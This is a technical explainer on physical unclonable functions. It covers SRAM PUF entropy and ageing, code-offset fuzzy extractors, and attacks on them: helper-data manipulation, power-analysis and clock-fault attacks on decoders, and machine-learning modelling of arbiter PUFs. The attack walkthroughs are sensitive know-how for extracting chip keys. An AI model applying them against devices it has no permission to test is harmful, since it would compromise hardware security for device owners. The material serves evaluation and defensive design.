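- **Min-entropy** measures how hard the response is to guess. If an attacker's best guess is right with probability *p*, the min-entropy is −log<sub>2</sub> *p* bits. A fair bit has a min-entropy of 1, and a bit that is 1 with probability 0.627 has 0.67.

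The most thorough measurements here are in *Long-term Continuous Assessment of SRAM PUF and Source of Random Numbers* (2020), by Wang, Selimis and colleagues at Intrinsic ID, a vendor of SRAM PUFs. They switched 16 Arduino boards on and off every 5.4 seconds for two years, about 11 million times each, and read part of the SRAM at every power-up. At the start, an average of 2.49 per cent of bits differed from the reference. Any two chips differed in 46.8 per cent of bits, and 62.7 per cent of bits were 1s.

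The bias accounts for the whole shortfall in uniqueness. Two chips whose cells independently come up as 1 with probability 0.627 would differ in 2 × 0.627 × 0.373, or 46.8 per cent, of places. Wang and colleagues estimated the min-entropy at 0.649 bits per cell by counting, for each position, how many of the 16 chips had a 1 there. This method underestimates min-entropy when there are few chips, and would give only about 0.75 for 16 perfectly random chips, rather than the true value of 1.

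*DUFT* reports worse figures for other parts, with 0.38 bits per cell for 32 Cypress memory chips and 0.45 for 28 STM32 microcontrollers, counting only stable cells. It attributes the low figures to a poor sample of chips with common die variations, and calls them engineering estimates, not a cryptographic proof. A designer therefore has to measure the actual part rather than rely on a typical figure for SRAM.

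Ageing makes SRAM cells less reliable. A transistor's threshold rises slowly while it is switched on, and the transistor that switches on in each cell is the one with the lower threshold. The mismatch between the two therefore shrinks, and noise can flip more of the cells. In Wang and colleagues' two-year test, the error rate rose from 2.49 to 2.97 per cent, while the bias and uniqueness hardly changed. Most of the rise came early, because a cell that has begun to flip spends time in both states, which ages both transistors. In an earlier test that sped up ageing with heat and high voltage, the error rate rose from 5.3 to 7.2 per cent. The two-year test is closer to ordinary use, but it ran at room temperature on 5-volt microcontrollers.

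Temperature changes can require more redundancy than ageing does. Lebedev and colleagues considered 256 pairs of oscillators generous for a 128-bit secret under normal conditions, but they cite earlier work that recommended 450 pairs for the range of temperatures a car experiences. Another remedy is to test the cells at enrolment and ignore the unstable ones. *ASCH-PUF* (2023) reports that masking 24 per cent of the bits in a custom PUF circuit eliminated observed errors, and that the share needed stayed below 26 per cent when two chips underwent 96 hours of accelerated ageing.

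### The code-offset fuzzy extractor

The standard way to get a stable key from these readings is the code-offset construction. It uses an error-correcting code, a set of bit strings called codewords that differ from one another in enough places that a decoder can recognise a codeword even when a few of its bits are wrong. Delvaux, Gu and colleagues (2015) describe the procedure in *Helper Data Algorithms for PUF-Based Key Generation*. The procedure uses exclusive-or (⊕) throughout.

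Enrolment happens once, in a secure place:

1. The chip reads its response *r*, preferably taking a majority vote over several readings of each cell.
2. It picks a random codeword *w* and stores *h* = *r* ⊕ *w* as helper data.
3. It hashes *r* to get the key, then discards *r*, *w* and the key.

Each time the chip needs the key, it reconstructs it:

1. It takes a new reading *r′*, which differs from *r* wherever a cell has flipped.
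2. It computes *r′* ⊕ *h*. The result is *w* with an error at each flipped cell.
3. The decoder corrects the errors and returns *w*.
4. The chip computes *w* ⊕ *h*, which is the original *r*, and hashes it to get the same key.

A three-cell example uses the simplest code, whose only codewords are 000 and 111. If the enrolled response is 101 and the random codeword is 111, the helper data is 010. Suppose the last cell later flips, so the chip reads 100. Combining this with 010 gives 110, which a majority vote corrects to 111. Combining 111 with 010 then restores the enrolled response, 101.

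Because *r* is not perfectly random, the hash compresses it into a shorter key in which every bit is hard to guess. Hashing cannot add entropy, so *r* must still have enough left after an attacker has read the helper data. Designers assume that attackers can read this data, since a chip with a secure place for it could store the key there instead. A separate danger is that an attacker could also alter the helper data.

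### A worked design

Suppose a chip must cope with 15 per cent of its cells flipping, a cautious allowance for extremes of temperature, voltage and age. The designer combines two codes. Each bit of the outer code is spread over 11 cells, and a majority vote recovers it. The vote goes wrong if at least 6 of the 11 cells flip:

Σ<sub>*i* = 6…11</sub> C(11, *i*) × 0.15<sup>*i*</sup> × 0.85<sup>11−*i*</sup> = 0.00266

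So 0.27 per cent of the bits are still wrong. The outer code is the extended Golay code, which encodes 12 bits as 24 and corrects up to 3 errors. A block fails if 4 or more of its bits are wrong, which happens in about 5.1 of every 10 million blocks.

Eleven blocks carry 11 × 12 = 132 bits, enough for a 128-bit key, and use 11 × 24 × 11 = 2,904 cells. The key is correct only if all eleven blocks are, so the chance of failure is about 5.6 in a million, above the one in a million that Delvaux and colleagues give as a common limit. Repeating each bit 13 times instead of 11 lowers that chance to about 0.3 in a million and takes 3,432 cells.

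These figures are averages. Most real cells are nearly always right and a few are close to random, rather than all flipping 15 per cent of the time. Some chips have more bad cells than others and so fail more often. Delvaux and colleagues warn that an average rate hides this spread, which matters to a manufacturer whose customers expect every chip to work.

### Counting what the helper data reveals

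The helper data for a group of 11 cells shows which of them agree, because the random codeword either leaves the whole group unchanged or flips all of it. An attacker who reads the helper data can narrow 2,048 possible responses to two, one the bitwise complement of the other, so the group has at most one bit of secrecy left. The Golay code then reveals up to 12 more bits in every block of 24.

In general, a code that turns *k* bits into *n* reveals at most *n* − *k* bits about the response:

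min-entropy left ≥ min-entropy of the response − (*n* − *k*)

Here the helper data can reveal 2,904 − 132 = 2,772 bits. A key with 128 bits of min-entropy therefore needs a response with at least 2,772 + 128 = 2,900 bits of min-entropy, or 0.9986 bits from each of the 2,904 cells. If the only flaw is bias, the share of 1s must not exceed 50.05 per cent.

The SRAM that Wang and colleagues measured falls far short of this. Its cells produce 62.7 per cent 1s, so 2,904 of them have about 1,956 bits of min-entropy. The helper data might reveal more than that, so the bound guarantees no secrecy.

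That doesn't prove the key is exposed, because the bound is a worst case. It assumes that every redundant bit of helper data leaks a full bit of information about the cells, as it would if they were perfectly random. Helper data leaks less when the cells are biased. If most cells are 1s, an attacker already expects two neighbouring cells to agree, so learning from the helper data that they do adds little.

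Delvaux and colleagues calculated the exact min-entropy loss for repetition codes when the cells are biased but independent. The helper data narrow the response to two opposite candidates, and the attacker picks the one with more cells at the common value. This guess is right whenever fewer than half of the cells had the uncommon value. For a group of 11 cells, each with a 62.7 per cent chance of being 1, the guess is right with probability 0.81, which leaves 0.30 bits of min-entropy, compared with zero under the standard bound.

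The exact figure is still too low for a 128-bit key. The design's 264 groups together keep about 80 bits of min-entropy, and the Golay code reveals part of that, so a nominal 128-bit key made this way from these cells would have less than 80 bits. The standard bound is pessimistic, but the design is unsafe by either calculation.

### Debiasing and better codes

If the bias is small, the designer can compensate by adding cells. Each extra block helps as long as it contains more entropy than its helper data reveals. This holds up to 51.6 per cent 1s by the standard bound, and up to about 58 per cent by the exact figure for the repetition code. At 53 per cent, 19 blocks (5,016 cells) would be enough, instead of 11. At 62.7 per cent, no number of extra blocks can guarantee a secure key by either calculation.

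A larger bias requires debiasing, and the classic method is John von Neumann's. The chip takes its cells in pairs, discards pairs that agree, and keeps the first bit of each pair that differs. If the cells are independent, the pairs 01 and 10 are equally likely however biased the cells are, so the bits it keeps are fair. The chip records the positions of these pairs in the helper data, which doesn't reveal their values. With 62.7 per cent 1s, only 47 per cent of pairs differ, so 2,904 fair bits would take about 12,400 cells. Refinements that also extract bits from discarded pairs have reduced the number of cells needed for a 128-bit key to 4,890, even when 15 per cent of cells flip and only a quarter are 1s. A designer who has measured the bias can therefore compensate for it with more chip area.

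Correlations between cells are harder to handle, because all these calculations assume the cells are independent. Delvaux and colleagues list correlation as an open problem and expect it to increase the leakage.

Better codes and a lower error rate reduce the number of cells needed. The table gives the failure rate for a whole key of 132 bits before hashing, and the largest share of 1s for which the standard bound guarantees 128 bits.

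| Cells that may flip | Code | Cells used | Failures per million keys | Largest share of 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11-fold repetition, Golay | 2,904 | 5.6 | 50.05% |
| 15% | 13-fold repetition, Golay | 3,432 | 0.3 | 50.04% |
| 3% | 3-fold repetition, Golay | 792 | 5.5 | 50.18% |
| 6% | 3-fold repetition, one 256-bit block correcting 17 errors | 768 | 0.0003 | 50.18% |

The last design tolerates twice the errors of the one above it, uses slightly fewer cells and fails far less often, because one long block corrects errors more efficiently than eleven short ones. However, it needs a more complicated decoder.

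The decoder can also use information that is lost when a response is reduced to a 0 or 1. An oscillator comparison gives a number, and Fischer (2024), in *Helper Data Schemes for Coded Modulation and Shaping in Physical Unclonable Functions*, shows that suitable codes can reliably extract up to 2 bits from each such element. Storing each bit's reliability as helper data is riskier because, as Delvaux and colleagues found, it makes the code-offset helper data leak more when the cells are biased.

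Lebedev and colleagues' processor, Sanctum, avoids the entropy count. It picks a random 128-bit secret *s* and publishes *b* = *As* + *e*, where *A* is a fixed public matrix of bits and *e* is the PUF response. Without *e*, finding *s* means solving a large set of equations, many of them wrong, which cryptographers believe is hard. To recover *s*, the chip measures *e* again and uses the size of each frequency difference to identify the reliable bits. It then picks 128 equations with reliable bits and solves them for *s*. Only 29 per cent of random choices of equations have a unique solution, so the chip tries about three or four sets on average. The helper data's security rests on an assumption about computational difficulty, as it does for most public-key cryptography.

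### Booting and attesting from a PUF key

*Hardware-Rooted Device Identity for IoT* (Sisinni, Ferro and colleagues, 2026) combines a ring-oscillator PUF with the Device Identifier Composition Engine (DICE), a Trusted Computing Group standard for deriving a device's keys from a secret and the software it runs. The prototype is a RISC-V processor on an FPGA.

At its first start in the factory, the device generates a random seed and repeats each bit several times. It XORs the result with the PUF response and stores the output as helper data. This is the code-offset construction with a repetition code, except that the key comes from the random seed instead of the response. The device derives an identity key pair from the seed and sends the public key to the manufacturer for certification, so the manufacturer never sees the private key.

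At every later start, unchangeable code in the processor does the following:

1. It measures the PUF, applies the helper data and recovers the seed by majority vote.
2. It derives the identity key pair and checks it against the certificate. If they do not match, the device stops.
3. It verifies the signature on the next piece of software and hashes that software.
4. As the H100 does with its fused secret, it mixes the seed with the software's hash to derive an attestation key pair, and certifies that key with the identity key. Changed software would produce a different key.
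5. It erases the intermediate values, blocks later software from reaching the PUF or the identity key, and hands over the attestation key.

A verifier can then check the certificates much as it does for an H100.

Recovery of a 512-bit seed worked in a million consecutive trials. That result is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about three in a million, so it does not quite establish the usual limit. The PUF's reported uniqueness of 49.2 to 49.5 per cent comes from ten copies of the circuit on a single FPGA, which is weaker evidence than ten separate chips would give. Sisinni and colleagues treat leakage through the helper data as out of scope, but their seed is long enough to tolerate some. With 13-fold repetition and 52 per cent 1s (near the edge of the range they report), the exact formula leaves 0.84 bits per group, or about 430 in all, if the PUF's bits are independent.

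The design also lets the owner renew an identity by enrolling again with a fresh seed. Sisinni and colleagues say that the new identity does not depend on compromised credentials, which is true if the thief has only a key derived from the old seed by a one-way function. But a thief who has the old seed itself can recover the new one if both enrolments used the same PUF bits. Combining the old and new helper data by exclusive-or cancels the PUF response, apart from a few errors, and leaves the two seeds combined, so the thief can remove the old seed to get the new one. Using different oscillator comparisons for each enrolment would prevent this.

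Sanctum instead allows enrolment only once, which the chip enforces by checking a fuse. Lebedev and colleagues were concerned that a curious manufacturer might repeat enrolment and learn about the PUF from the results. The fuse holds no secret, so an attacker would gain nothing by reading it.

### What a PUF gains over fuses

With the power off, a chip with an SRAM PUF contains only the helper data and a set of slightly mismatched transistors. To read the PUF in that state, an attacker would have to measure the mismatch in each pair of transistors finely enough to predict the cell's power-up value. The advantage over fuses depends on nobody finding a practical way to do that, and antifuses also seemed unreadable until someone found an effect that revealed their state.

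A chip without a PUF can also keep its key from the manufacturer, by generating a random key internally and burning it into its own fuses. Lebedev and colleagues note that their boot and attestation protocols would work equally well with a stored secret.

A PUF does not protect the key while the chip is using it. The response passes through a readout circuit and a decoder, and the key sits in registers or memory while the processor signs with it. Sanctum erases its device key as soon as it has signed the boot software, and Sisinni and colleagues' design does much the same with the identity key. This shortens the exposure, but the chip regenerates the key at every start, and an attacker who owns the chip can restart it as often as necessary. The attestation key must stay available for as long as the device answers verifiers.

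## Attacks through the helper data

The entropy calculations for a PUF key assume that the attacker reads the helper data but leaves it unchanged. An attacker who can also write it can alter it and observe whether the chip still rebuilds the right key. The chip combines the altered data with its secret response, so whether it succeeds can depend on the secret bits. Each trial reveals at most one bit, but the attacker can run as many trials as the chip allows. Most of these attacks leave the package closed and the chip working, so an evaluator should try them before attacks that need a microscope.

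Designers have to assume that attackers can write the helper data. It is often stored in a separate memory chip, so anyone holding the board can overwrite it there or change it on its way to the processor. Delvaux and colleagues assume the same of memory on the chip itself. Write access also gives read access, because if overwriting a bit with 0 causes no failure, the bit was already 0.

How much of the result the attacker can see depends on how the chip uses its key. If the chip decrypts its own start-up software, the attacker sees only whether it started, but a chip that encrypts or signs with whatever key it derives reveals more, because different keys produce different outputs. This includes a chip that signs attestation reports, unless it first compares the key with its certificate and stops if they do not match, as Sisinni and colleagues' prototype does.

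### A test on three cells

Suppose a chip encodes a random 128-bit seed by repeating each bit three times, and derives its key from the seed. One seed bit is 1, so its codeword is 111. The three cells for that bit read 101, the stored offset is 010, and combining the two gives 111 again. Suppose also that the designer had two candidate cells for the first position, A and B, and chose A as the more reliable. A pointer bit in the helper data records that choice. The attacker proceeds in two steps:

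1. The attacker flips the second offset bit, which makes the offset 000. The chip now gets 101, the majority vote still returns 1, and the key is right. The group has used up the one error it can correct.
2. The attacker flips the pointer bit, so the chip reads B instead of A. If B is also 1, the chip gets 101 again and the key is right. If B is 0, the chip gets 001, the vote returns 0, and the key is wrong.

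Success therefore means that A and B are equal, and failure means that they differ. If noise flips each cell once in a hundred readings, the group fails about 2 per cent of the time when the cells are equal and 98 per cent when they differ, so a few repetitions are enough to distinguish the two cases.

This comparison alone reveals little, because B is not part of the key. But if the pointers can reach any cell, the attacker can compare A with one cell from each of the other 127 groups. The offsets already show which cells within a group agree, so these comparisons narrow the whole response to two candidates, one the complement of the other. At five trials each, the comparisons take 635 trials. Delvaux and colleagues describe this kind of attack on schemes that select reliable cells, and it works even if the chip shows only success or failure.

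The attack fails without the pointer because flipping an offset bit adds one error whatever the cell contains, so repeated trials reveal how often the cell flips but not its value. Delvaux and colleagues found plain code-offset helper data secure against this kind of test as long as the code is linear, meaning that the exclusive-or of two codewords is always a codeword. Repetition and Golay codes are linear.

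The danger comes mainly from the extra data that designers store with the offsets. Masks for unstable cells and the position lists used in debiasing determine which cells the chip reads. An attacker can also change stored reliabilities, marking a cell as random so that the decoder ignores it. For a small code with 16 codewords and noiseless cells, Delvaux and colleagues show that four patterns of altered reliabilities can be enough to identify the codeword.

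Splitting the response into blocks makes this worse when an attacker can test each block separately. Eleven blocks with 12 secret bits each have 2<sup>132</sup> combinations, but testing one block at a time takes at most 11 × 2<sup>12</sup>, or 45,056, guesses.

### Published designs that failed

*Key-recovery Attacks on Various RO PUF Constructions via Helper Data Manipulation* (Delvaux and Verbauwhede, 2014) describes attacks on four ways of making keys from ring oscillators. One design stores a list of the oscillator pairs the chip compares. Swapping two entries in the list swaps two response bits, which changes nothing if the bits are equal and causes two errors if they differ. Comparing the first bit with each of the others this way leaves two candidate keys.

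Another design stores a description of the smooth trend in oscillator frequency across the chip. The chip subtracts this trend to leave only the random variation. The attacker substitutes a false trend so steep that it decides almost every comparison. In an example with 40 oscillators, the attacker controls 19 of the 20 comparisons and tests whether the remaining one gives 0 or 1. Delvaux and Verbauwhede did not run these attacks on chips, but the attack on the list of pairs requires only that a device behave differently when its key is wrong.

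They did use measured data to attack the pattern-matching key generator, a design that avoids error-correcting codes. In each round, the chip produces a long stream of PUF bits. The helper data is a stretch of that stream, called the pattern, and the secret is its starting position. With 1,024 possible starting positions, a round yields 10 key bits. To recover them, the chip slides the pattern along a fresh stream until the number of mismatches falls below a threshold.

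The attacker shifts the pattern back one place by dropping its last bit and adding a guess for the unpublished bit in front. The chip then finds the pattern one position earlier, with one more mismatch if the guess is wrong. The chip normally tolerates that mismatch, so the attacker also flips some of the other pattern bits until reconstruction fails about half the time. The wrong guess then fails noticeably more often than the right one. The attacker repeats this for each earlier bit. When the pattern runs off the beginning of the stream, the chip can no longer find it, and the number of moves gives the secret position.

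Delvaux and Verbauwhede, in *Attacking PUF-Based Pattern Matching Key Generators via Helper Data Manipulation*, measured arbiter PUFs on 65 nm chips, combined them in groups of four by exclusive-or, and simulated the key generator in software. About 10,000 trials per guess were enough to recover the full key from the basic design. A 128-bit key would need 13 rounds and an average of about 130 million reconstructions, or about a day and a half at a thousand per second.

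A hash that checks the key stops the version just described, because moving the pattern changes the key. A second version leaves the key unchanged and looks for false matches instead. Forbidding patterns to overlap stops both versions, but for a 256-bit pattern it lengthens the stream from 1,279 to 262,144 bits per round. Delvaux and Verbauwhede suggest joining the ends of the stream into a circle. The attacker can still learn the bits, but there is no edge to reveal the starting position.

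### The robust fuzzy extractor and its limit

In their study of ring oscillators, Delvaux and Verbauwhede recommend the standard fuzzy extractor instead, which has a version designed for active attackers. Boyen and colleagues' robust fuzzy extractor of 2005 stores a single hash of the response and the helper data combined. When the chip reconstructs the response, it aborts if the hash does not match or if it had to correct more than *t* errors, where *t* is the number that the code can correct wherever they fall. The security proof depends on the error limit.

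In *Robust Fuzzy Extractors and Helper Data Manipulation Attacks Revisited*, Becker (2017) showed that the original construction cannot correct enough errors for practical PUFs, and that codes that do cannot meet the strict limit. For example, in the earlier design that combined 11-fold repetition with a Golay code, a block of 264 cells fails only if at least four of its 11-cell groups have six or more errors each, so the decoder is guaranteed to correct any 23 errors. If 15 per cent of the cells flip, a block has about 40 errors. The decoder nearly always corrects them because they are scattered, but a limit of 23 would reject more than 99 per cent of genuine readings. Even an ideal decoder for this code could guarantee to correct only 43 errors, and about a quarter of genuine blocks would exceed that.

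Becker found attacks that still work if a design keeps the hash but drops the limit, and Ali Pour, Afghah and colleagues (2022) reproduced one of them in *Helper Data Masking for Physically Unclonable Function-Based Key Generation Algorithms*. Their target used a Reed–Muller code with 32 codewords of 16 bits, which can always correct three errors. The attacker adds a chosen pattern of more than three errors to the helper data, so that the decoder returns one of only two codewords, both of which the attacker knows. The attacker can then work out the response that the chip will arrive at, compute the matching hash, and supply it. The chip accepts the result and uses a key that the attacker knows.

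Ali Pour and colleagues simulated the attack on data from ten SRAM PUFs, with 100 attempts on each. The attack sometimes succeeded against responses of up to 128 bits but never against 256 bits. The failure at 256 bits is weak evidence of safety because 100 attempts were too few. Eight blocks leave the attacker 256 combinations, and sixteen leave 65,536.

The 128-bit responses were also weaker than their length suggests. As *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection* (2025) points out, an attacker can always try every codeword, and eight blocks with 32 codewords each allow only 2<sup>40</sup> combinations. A key with 128 bits of security would need at least 26 blocks, and the attack would leave only 2<sup>26</sup> combinations, or about 67 million.

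A forced key is of limited use against attestation because no certificate covers it. It is more dangerous when the chip encrypts data with the key it derives. The attack might also threaten the original key. The codeword that the decoder returns may depend on the original codeword, and if it does, each successful match reveals something about the real response.

The choice of decoder greatly affects how well a code resists the attack. Ali Pour and colleagues report from Becker's analysis that BCH codes, a common family of block codes, resist it well when the chip uses syndrome decoding, which locates the errors algebraically. Syndrome decoding is less efficient for codes that carry few secret bits.

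Theorists are still looking for a replacement. *Robust and Reusable Fuzzy Extractors for Low-entropy Rate Randomness Sources* (2024) presents a construction that detects alterations with a message authentication code, a checksum that requires a secret key, and proves that the code is secure even if the alterations shift that key. The construction also allows repeated enrolment from the same source, which was the weak point when Sisinni and colleagues renewed identities. The proofs apply to sources with a particular structure, so a designer would have to show that a given PUF has that structure.

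Attacks through helper data remain an open practical problem in 2026. *DUFT* still describes stored helper data as the standard way to correct errors in a PUF's response, and Karimian warns that a security model must account for active manipulation of that data as well as its passive exposure.

### Leakage and faults in the decoder

Reconstruction is also a physical process, and *Early RTL Analysis for SCA Vulnerability in Fuzzy Extractors* (2020) reports that most known attacks on fuzzy extractors target it. One method combines altered helper data with measurements of the chip's power consumption or electromagnetic emissions. According to *A Survey on Physical Unclonable Function (PUF)-based Security Solutions* (2019), the attacker tries different versions of the helper data and takes the bit pattern with the lowest power consumption as the correct codeword.

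The usual defence is codeword masking. Before decoding, the chip XORs the data with a fresh random codeword. In a linear code, the sum of two codewords is another codeword, so the decoder works normally even though its input changes every time. The chip removes the mask after decoding.

In *When the Decoder Has to Look Twice*, Ruchti, Gruber and Pehl (2022) attacked the decoder by causing faults instead of measuring emissions. They targeted a fuzzy commitment scheme, which hides a chosen key as Sisinni and colleagues' prototype hides its seed. They built it on an FPGA with a 7-fold repetition code and a BCH code that turns 64 key bits into 127 and corrects ten errors. The bits enter the BCH decoder one at a time. An extra clock pulse at the right moment makes the circuit capture the incoming bit before its signal has settled, and whether this causes an error depends on the secret data. The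 attacker first alters the helper data to bring the decoder close to its limit, so that one more error makes key recovery fail. The attacker then learns the secret bit by bit from whether key recovery succeeds.

The attacker must first profile the target, or another device of the same model, to find the right timing. Some features that make a PUF reliable also help the attacker. The repetition code removes most of the noise before the BCH decoder, which makes the effect of the extra pulse easier to see. An attacker who can alter the helper data can also cancel lasting changes in the response caused by ageing or temperature.

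Ruchti and colleagues also succeeded without altering the helper data, using timing they had found on other devices. Hashing the helper data with the key does not help against this, because there is no alteration to detect. The attack also worked on hardware with codeword masking, so they conclude that the timing of the masking is critical. These results come from one FPGA implementation whose decoder takes its bits one at a time. The clock is probably harder to control precisely on a finished chip that generates its own.

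### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public hash of the key and helper data | Pass-or-fail tests of altered helper data | A forced decoder result with a matching hash |
| Helper data mixed into the key | The same tests, if the chip shows only success or failure | Tests on a chip that uses whatever key it derives |
| Helper data in OTP memory | Overwriting | Faults during reading or decoding |
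| Limit on failed attempts | Attacks that need thousands of failures | Attacks that need only a few |
| Codeword masking | Power and electromagnetic measurements of the decoder | Badly timed masks, which clock faults can defeat |
| Masked helper data | A quick search after forcing the decoder | A longer search |

A stored hash has to cover the helper data. In the three-cell test, the altered helper data still produces the original key when A and B are equal, so a hash of the key alone would match and the attacker would learn that they are equal.

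Mixing the helper data into the key removes that signal. Every alteration then changes the key, so a chip that reveals only success or failure fails every time. But if the chip signs with the altered key, the attacker can repeat the trial and check whether the signatures all verify under the same public key. If they do, the decoder's output is stable, and the attacker has recovered the signal.

OTP memory suits helper data better than keys. Helper data is public, so an attacker gains nothing by reading it with an ion beam. The chip must lock the memory after enrolment, or an attacker could program bits that are still blank. Ali Pour and colleagues object that the extra memory is expensive and undermines the reason for using a PUF. Their objection is fair for a cheap sensor, but a large processor usually has fuses already.

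Alternatively, the manufacturer can digitally sign the helper data, and the chip can verify the signature before using the data. The chip then only has to protect a public key from alteration. Delvaux and colleagues credit this scheme with full protection against physical attacks that rely on manipulating the helper data, but it does not protect against faults that require no manipulation.

A limit of 50 failed attempts would stop both the attack on pattern matching, which causes tens of millions of failures, and the three-cell attack, which would cause only about 300. A genuine chip that fails once in a million starts would take about 50 million starts to reach that limit. The chip has to record each attempt before starting it, or the attacker can cut the power before the count goes up. This is awkward in OTP memory, where every start would permanently use up a bit.

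Ali Pour and colleagues propose masked helper data, which hides part of the helper data under a mask from a second PUF response, at a position that depends on the mask. For 256 bits of helper data, each 16-bit mask adds about five bits to the attacker's search, and four masks add about 20 bits, making it roughly a million times larger. The simulated attacks stopped at 100,000 attempts, so they do not show how the scheme fares against an attacker who makes more.

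Another option is to take the decoder off the chip. *Lightweight (Reverse) Fuzzy Extractor with Multiple Referenced PUF Responses* (Gao, Su and colleagues, 2018) builds on a scheme in which the chip only generates helper data and a server corrects the errors, so the chip has no reconstruction step to manipulate. But the server must store the chip's response, and anyone who steals it can impersonate the chip. Delvaux and colleagues also warn that repeatedly publishing new helper data might leak more than publishing it once. The scheme is better suited to a company authenticating its own devices than to attestation to outsiders.

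### What an evaluator has to check

An evaluator should begin with the exact format of the helper data, which published designs often leave out. Delvaux and Verbauwhede point out, for example, that in the design that stores oscillator pairs, a list that always names the faster oscillator first reveals the entire key to anyone who reads it. The format also shows whether the helper data contains only offsets or also pointers, reliabilities and other values that an attacker could use for comparisons.

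The evaluator then needs to find out whether anyone can change the helper data after enrolment, including while it travels between chips, and whether the enrolment function still works. If the data can be changed, the evaluator needs to test the decoder with more errors than it is designed to correct, because a proof that covers only correctable errors does not establish how the decoder behaves when there are more.

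The evaluator should examine the chip's reaction to a failed reconstruction just as carefully. A different error message, a longer delay or a change in power consumption can each give the attacker the one bit these attacks need. The evaluator should also record how many failures the chip tolerates and whether the failure count survives a loss of power.

Access to the clock, supply voltage and temperature can help an attacker even if the helper data is fixed. Ruchti and colleagues note that an attacker can make the PUF less noisy by choosing favourable conditions, or add errors by running the chip outside its specified range. Authenticating the helper data therefore does not ensure that the decoder is safe, so the evaluator also has to test the decoder under faults.

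## Predicting arbiter PUFs with machine learning

Helper-data attacks target weak PUFs. Anyone can send challenges to a strong PUF and read its responses, so an attacker can record some of them and try to predict the rest. For a plain arbiter PUF, this takes a few thousand responses and less than a second of computing, and the attacker doesn't have to open the package or damage the chip. Designers have responded with more complicated circuits, but better attacks have broken most of the prominent ones within a few years.

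### The race as a sum of delays

An arbiter PUF's response depends on which of two copies of a signal gets through its stages first. Let *D* be the lead of the copy on the upper path, in picoseconds. A challenge bit of 0 sends both copies straight through a stage, which adds a small amount *a* to *D*. A bit of 1 swaps the copies between paths, so *D* changes sign, and the stage then adds a different amount *b*. Manufacturing variation determines *a* and *b* for each stage.

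One formula covers both cases if *c* is +1 for a challenge bit of 0 and −1 for a bit of 1. After stage *i*, the lead is

*D<sub>i</sub>* = *c<sub>i</sub>*(*D*<sub>*i*−1</sub> + *α<sub>i</sub>*) + *β<sub>i</sub>*, where *α<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>* − *b<sub>i</sub>*)/2 and *β<sub>i</sub>* = (*a<sub>i</sub>* + *b<sub>i</sub>*)/2.

Applying it three times gives the final lead of a three-stage PUF:

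*D* = *α*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>1</sub>*c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub> + (*β*<sub>1</sub> + *α*<sub>2</sub>)*c*<sub>2</sub>*c*<sub>3</sub> + (*β*<sub>2</sub> + *α*<sub>3</sub>)*c*<sub>3</sub> + *β*<sub>3</sub>

The delay terms, called weights, are fixed for each chip. The products of *c* depend only on the challenge, so anyone can compute them. The product for stage *i*, *x<sub>i</sub>*, is +1 if the challenge swaps the signals an even number of times from that stage to the end, and −1 if odd. These products and a constant 1 for the last term form the parity vector. The response is the sign of the dot product of the weights and the parity vector. A PUF with *k* stages has *k* + 1 weights, so a 64-stage PUF's responses to all 2<sup>64</sup> possible challenges depend on only 65 weights.

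Suppose the three stages add +4, −2 and +3 when the signals go straight, and −2, +4 and +1 when they cross. The weights are then 3, −2, 2 and 2, so *D* = 3*x*<sub>1</sub> − 2*x*<sub>2</sub> + 2*x*<sub>3</sub> + 2. For the challenge 010, the upper path leads by 4 after the first stage. The second stage crosses the signals, which reverses the lead to −4, and adds 4, leaving a tie. The third stage adds 3, so the final difference is 3. The formula gives the same result, −3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 3.

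| Challenge | *x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>, *x*<sub>3</sub> | *D* | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | +1, +1, +1 | 5 | 1 |
| 010 | −1, −1, +1 | 3 | 1 |
| 100 | −1, +1, +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 110 | +1, −1, +1 | 9 | 1 |

An attacker who has seen only the first three responses can be certain of the fourth without knowing any of the delays. Adding the parity vectors for 000 and 010 and subtracting the one for 100 gives the vector for 110, so the leads combine in the same way. The first two leads are positive and the third is negative, so the fourth must be positive.

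### Learning 65 numbers

From each response, the attacker learns whether one weighted sum is positive or negative, and a few thousand responses tightly constrain the weights. The standard method for finding the weights is logistic regression, which starts with random weights and computes the probability that each known challenge gives a 1. It then adjusts the weights to make the observed responses more likely, and repeats until the predictions stop improving.

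Rührmair, Sehnke and colleagues (2010), in *Modeling Attacks on Physical Unclonable Functions*, measured how little data this needs. For a simulated 64-stage PUF, 640 challenge-response pairs gave 95 per cent accuracy in 0.01 seconds on a consumer computer, and 2,555 pairs gave 99 per cent in 0.13 seconds. A 128-stage PUF needed 39,200 pairs and 2.1 seconds for 99.9 per cent. They found that an attacker needs roughly 0.5 × (*k* + 1)/*ε* pairs, where *k* is the number of stages and *ε* is the share of wrong predictions. Doubling the number of stages therefore squares the number of possible challenges but only roughly doubles the number of pairs the attacker must collect.

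About 5 per cent of a real 64-stage PUF's responses change when its temperature changes by 45 degrees, so a verifier has to accept some errors, and a model that is right 95 per cent of the time is about as good as the chip. The 2010 attacks used simulated delays, but the group later confirmed them on measurements from real chips.

### Combining several chains

The XOR arbiter PUF sends the same challenge to several arbiter PUFs, called chains, and outputs the exclusive-or of their responses. This gives the attacker more weights to find, but six chains of 64 stages still have only 390. The attack is harder because the attacker never sees the response of any one chain. Logistic regression can settle on a poor set of weights that no small adjustment improves, and the attacker then has to start again from another random point. Rührmair and colleagues estimate that going from five chains to six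 at 64 stages multiplies the expected number of restarts by about 11, unless the attacker collects more challenge-response pairs.

The attack learned four 64-stage chains from 12,000 challenge-response pairs in under four minutes, but six chains took 200,000 pairs and 31 hours. With five 128-stage chains, giving each chain a different rearrangement of the challenge raised the attack time from under 17 hours to 267 days on one processor core.

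Noise limits how many chains a designer can use, because an error in any chain flips the output. If each chain gives its correct response 98 per cent of the time, the combined response is correct 86 per cent of the time with 8 chains, 76 per cent with 16 and 64 per cent with 32. Rührmair and colleagues therefore suggested using longer chains, which do not make the output noisier, and judged that their attack could not break a PUF with eight chains of 512 stages. For several years, designers could reasonably believe that a large enough XOR arbiter PUF was safe.

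### What unreliable responses reveal

Noise changes a response only when the race is close. If a response varies when the attacker repeats a challenge, at least one chain's lead was probably near zero. Becker, in *The Gap Between Promise and Reality*, used this in 2015 to attack the chains one at a time:

1. The attacker sends each challenge several times and scores how consistent the response is.
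2. A program generates random sets of weights for a single chain and predicts which challenges would produce a close race.
3. It keeps the sets whose predictions best match the scores, combines and varies them, and repeats this over many generations.
4. Once the program has found one chain, the attacker runs it again to find another.

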